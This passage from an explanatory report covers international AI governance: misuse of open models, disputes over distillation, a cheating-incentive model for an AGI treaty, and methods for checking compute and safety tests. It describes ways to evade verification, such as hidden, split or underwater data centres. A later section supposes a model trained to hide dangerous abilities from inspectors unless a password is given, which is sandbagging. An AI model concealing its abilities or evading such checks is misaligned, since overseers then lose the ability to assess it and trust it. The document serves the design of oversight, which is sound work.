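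Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

A national approval rule mostly delays this kind of misuse. Suppose an American regulator stopped Alder's developer from releasing it because it was too good at finding software flaws. On Epoch AI's figures, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model six or seven months later, without the safeguards the regulator wanted. Defenders could do a lot in six months, especially if the regulator let them use Alder to find and repair the flaws first. The refusal would achieve much less if defenders spent that time waiting for a licence.

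Restricting American open models would add little protection. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, four weeks after the more capable Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became available, so banning Ergo would not have kept attackers from getting the best downloadable model. US officials have also discussed restricting Chinese open models. American cloud companies would probably obey such a ban, but people who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

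Badly designed rules can also send customers to foreign models, as five Senate Democrats warned in August. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, use of the leading American companies' models rose by two-thirds in June, while use of the leading Chinese companies' models tripled. Price probably explains some of the difference, since DeepSeek's best model cost $0.04 per test task and Anthropic's Fable cost $2.75.

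Open models are a weaker objection to rules meant to prevent a loss of control. If the danger first appears in the world's most capable system, a leading developer will face it months before anyone can download an equivalent model, so a rule that covers the leading developers would apply early enough. But the rule would also have to lead to a solution that others could adopt within those months, or the same danger would return in an open model with no accountable owner.

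### The dispute over distillation

How long the gap lasts depends partly on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Each expensive answer could then be reused.

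Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers in many countries do it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor. When American officials raised the distillation of American models with Chinese officials in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. In September US agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

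The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The papers and patents that Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common, but not how much of the progress it explains. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only 64 days after Anthropic released the first model at its level. That left little time to copy that model, although Moonshot could have learned from earlier ones.

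How much of its lead an American developer would lose to a mandatory review depends on how Chinese developers build their models. If they rely mainly on the outputs of American models, a review that keeps a new model off the market for 60 days also delays its imitators, and the American developer loses little of its lead. If they rely mainly on their own engineering, they keep working during those 60 days, and a lead of 93 days could shrink to 33.

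## Whether states could agree on the procedures and check each other

An American government would find it easier to impose a 60-day review that used up most of a 93-day lead if Chinese developers had to wait as well. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, argued that uniform international rules would spread safety practices because each developer could expect its competitors to follow the rules too. But governments would want evidence that those competitors would comply. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but neither can trust the other to do so. Treaty verification, the methods states use to check that others keep an agreement, could give them grounds for trust.

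### When cheating pays

Suppose a state has joined an agreement and its leaders are considering a secret AGI project. Other states have a probability q of detecting the project in time to act. If they do, the cheating state loses L, through sanctions, lost chip supplies and rivals who restart their own projects. If they don't, it gains G, the value of its secret progress. The state does better by complying if

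qL > (1 − q)G

which is the same as **q > G / (G + L)**. If L is twice G, q must exceed one third.

| Gain from cheating, compared with the loss from detection | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

Leaders who believe that the first AGI will decide everything would expect to gain a great deal from cheating. They might also expect to lose little if caught, because a country with a decisive advantage could ignore sanctions. A verification system that would deter cheating on an ordinary trade agreement might therefore fail completely for AGI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller thought that secret projects would be so easy that most countries would break a treaty, and that a country losing the race might even start a nuclear war to stop the winner.

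Fear of AGI itself, by contrast, reduces the incentive to cheat. Suppose the prize is 10 times as large as the loss from detection, but a careless project could cause a disaster 100 times as large as that loss. If leaders put the chance of disaster at 10%, the expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so they would have no reason to cheat even if nobody could detect it. This is the situation Aguirre describes, in which AGI takes power from its makers. But the danger deters leaders only if they believe in it, and a government confident in its own engineers may not.

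### Whether an AGI project is easier to hide than a bomb

McGinnis and Miller claimed that a country could hide AGI research more easily than a nuclear programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted this even in 2015, because cutting-edge research tends to require large investments that other countries might notice.

The doubt was justified for the largest training runs. Training Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, in 12 weeks would take 40,000 H100 chips. They would cost about $1.25 billion and draw about 40 megawatts (MW), as much as roughly 30,000 American homes. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain for about 3,000 centrifuges, needs far less power, and foreign intelligence agencies still found it before Iran declared it in 2009.

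Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs of a computing centre disappear as it shrinks. The training times below assume the same chip speed as earlier sections.

| H100-class chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to train Alder | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 5 weeks | 3 hours |
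| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of that size | 48 weeks | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 9 years | 11 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 92 years | 16 weeks |

An agreement that covered only runs as large as Alder's would therefore be fairly easy to police, but one with a limit as low as MIRI's would not, since a cheat could exceed it in four months with a single container. Dangerous runs will also need less compute as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then in three years a site with 1,000 chips could train a model as capable as Alder in about 18 weeks.

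A state could also split a training run across several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and that one such run exchanged data only every 38 minutes. If the method worked at that scale, forty sites of 1,000 chips each would match Alder's cluster, but nobody has publicly shown that it does. Each site would look ordinary, though the state would need more staff and have more places to guard.

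Even large sites might go undetected if a state deliberately hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 chips under the sea, but that large training runs need so much hands-on repair that only a state determined to hide them would do so. Repairs would be much easier in a disused mine, and the builders could pass off construction as mining.

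McGinnis and Miller were therefore wrong about projects that train frontier models by today's methods, but they may still be right about the research behind them. A few dozen people with a small cluster can look for more efficient methods without attracting attention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on declared chips can't prevent a state from finding better methods in a secret data centre and using them there.

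### How states could check each other

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. Inspectors need to confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is using other chips in secret. The table combines this paper's assessment with those of Ansari and of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | What it can establish | Ready now | Needs development |
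|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Who owns the chips and roughly where they are | Trade data; video inspections | A full registry; chips that prove their location |
| Inspecting computing centres | Whether a site matches its declaration | Visits | Monitoring devices that a hostile state can't fool |
| Checking training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Nothing reliable enough for a treaty | Secure logs; methods for rerunning parts of a run |
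| Satellite and power data | Whether a large site exists | Detection above about 10 MW | Detection of small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that an insider knows about | Reporting programmes | Protection from the insider's own government |

**Counting chips** is easiest at the factory, since TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones and only three companies make the special memory they need. A treaty body could number each new chip and track it to a monitored site.

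The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to their owners. They expect further work to trace much of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, but smugglers have already shown that some chips can change hands undetected.

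A chip could help prove its location by answering a coded message from a computer at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. Ansari reports an estimate that a network for this would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a cruder check, in which an inspector asks a chip owner to send back particular chips at short notice. If the owner had diverted 1% of its chips, 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance of including a missing one. These methods were designed for export controls, so governments could try them before any treaty existed.

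Inspectors at a computing centre could count the machines, interview staff and confirm that idle chips were switched off. They couldn't tell what the chips did after the inspection, so they would want to leave instruments behind. Ansari reports that software can already recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to disguise the work. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who do this.

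**Checking training records** goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which Ansari summarises. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on and record its hash. The developer would later hand over a full account of the training run. Inspectors would take logs from a random sample of chips and check whether they matched the account. They could also repeat the training from one snapshot to check that it produced the next.

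This could expose a developer that secretly trained on forbidden data or ran for longer than it declared. But repeating the work takes a lot of computing. Suppose Alder's developer saved a snapshot every hour, dividing the run into 2,016 segments. If 5% of the segments were falsified, inspectors would need to repeat 59 of them for a 95% chance of exposing it. That would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips 14 weeks, longer than the original run, although inspectors could save time by checking shorter segments.

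Building the logs into new chips would also be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the feature would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough of the world's chips would take another four years. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices attached to the network cables, which engineers might be able to design and install after several months of concentrated work. Rivals could also examine these devices more easily than the inside of an advanced chip. No version of either the chips or the devices has yet survived serious attempts to defeat it.

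States can use **satellites** without needing permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of images but missed all four of the smaller ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal which company uses it.

Electricity records can show a steady day-and-night load, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to make up to 13 unnecessary visits at the 10 MW threshold and up to 300 at the 0.1 MW threshold. No published study has measured the real error rate, which could be very different.

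**Whistleblower programmes** need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them close to ready. They work better when more people know about a secret project. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government could lower the chance further by threatening people's families, and fewer people would know about the project if AI did more of the engineering.

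None of these methods alone would reliably reach the 91% chance of detection that the model requires when the prize is 10 times the penalty, but together they might. If four independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all four would miss it only one time in 16, so the combined chance of detection would be 94%. Baker and colleagues hope for six largely independent layers. But they point out that a cheat would choose the least protected route, and a small site staffed by loyal officers could evade satellites, power records and whistleblowers at once. The methods would then be far from independent, and the real chance of detection would be much lower than 94%.

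### Checking that the tests were done properly

All these methods can help show that somebody trained a large model. To enforce a treaty on development procedures, states would also have to check that the developer ran the prescribed tests, ran them well, and acted on the results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold, and of their developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Auditors from a rival country would need access to the model and to details of the developer's security, which the developer would most want to hide from them.

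Inspectors also have reason to keep their tests secret. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains knowledge about making one, and developers could train for any test they saw in advance. A hostile inspector could also misuse a test, for example by checking whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which Harack and colleagues note might reveal a weakness in the other country's defences.

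Their proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. With Alder, it might work like this:

1. During training, approved hardware records hashes of Alder's weights, code and data. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents.
2. The developer later brings encrypted copies of the files to the neutral centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, so the developer can't substitute a tamer model.
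4. They run the inspectors' encrypted tests on Alder and release only the result.

Part of this checking already works on a small scale. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have shown that organisations can inspect an agreed program and run it on their private data without revealing that data to each other. The demonstration used confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips that hides data even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

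Even in a perfectly secure centre, inspectors could miss a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could train Alder to hide them unless the user typed a password. Alder would then appear to lack them during the inspectors' tests and do everything its makers wanted afterwards. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether skilled people with full access to the model could catch this. Each side would also need the right to refuse a test that seemed designed to steal secrets, but could use that right to avoid a test it expected to fail. Records of computation would also leave out human decisions, such as why OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert.

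Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, suggested using machines as inspectors. A machine could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but be able to report only treaty violations. This would solve the secrecy problem if both sides trusted the machine. Both would currently have little reason to, since AI models have misbehaved in tests and either government might suspect the other of tampering with the inspector.

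Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. That forecast covers technical rules, such as a required test score. Baker and colleagues add that verifying a score doesn't establish that the test measures the right danger. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), researchers don't yet know how to verify that all frontier development follows a safety case.

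A halt would be easier to verify than the more permissive proposals. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large runs would only have to establish that none took place, whereas inspectors enforcing government approval or binding safety plans would have to judge the quality of work inside a rival's laboratories. This advantage shrinks if the ban's limit is so low that hidden sites can exceed it.

### What weapons treaties suggest

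The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. Its inspectors measure declared uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After that programme was discovered in 1991, the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, though only in countries that accept them.

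North Korea shows that detecting a violation isn't enough to stop it. Inspectors found inconsistencies in its plutonium declaration in 1992, but it still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA can only report a violation to other states and the UN Security Council, which may disagree about what to do. In the model's terms, q was high but L was too small.

Like nuclear material, chips are physical and made in few places, so Ansari borrows the IAEA's standard for monitoring equipment, under which tampering must leave evidence but needn't be impossible. Weights are much harder to control than plutonium because a thief can copy them in minutes and leave the original in place. The politics also differ, because the nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their weapons and inspections mostly cover the others, while inspections under an AGI treaty would have to start with the United States and China.

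A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors in. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with making the treaty possible. But inspectors can recognise a missile more easily than an inadequately tested model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules for protecting commercial secrets. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. During a short-notice "challenge inspection", a country can cover sensitive equipment and lock away unrelated papers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show that it is complying. An AI treaty could include similar rules, but the sensitive part of an AI laboratory is usually what inspectors would need to check.

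By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons, but this did not cover undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons after joining. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so governments may leave even a strong inspection power unused when they fear retaliation or embarrassment.

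The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspections since it took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever, with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments learned much of what they know about the programme from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. AGI research is probably more like biology than missiles, because the same laboratory can do both harmless and forbidden work, and its owner has commercial reasons to keep inspectors out.

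Governments can sometimes avoid the problem by banning only what they can detect. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A similar AI agreement might start by covering training runs that need more than 100 MW, long before anyone could check the quality of a safety test.

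### The diplomacy of 2026

After a summit with China in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without describing any, while the Chinese account included a call for AI to remain under human control.

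US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written version would be hard to check, since Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as the least verifiable they studied. The incident channel is more promising, because Harack and colleagues consider an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks workable today, and a government that receives a warning can often test it for itself.

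Britain wants something closer to common procedures. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the plan at least involves the right governments. It doesn't yet specify who would carry out the checks or what would happen to a country that refused.

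Neither of those two governments has signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or shared limits on risk. A signatory could skip a test by deciding that it wasn't appropriate.

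UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the most ambitious timetable on 23 November, asking countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments could agree on principles by then, and perhaps on reporting incidents and counting new chips. They are very unlikely to have a trusted way to check each other's safety tests by then. Harack and colleagues estimate that this would take until about 2031 if a serious effort began now.
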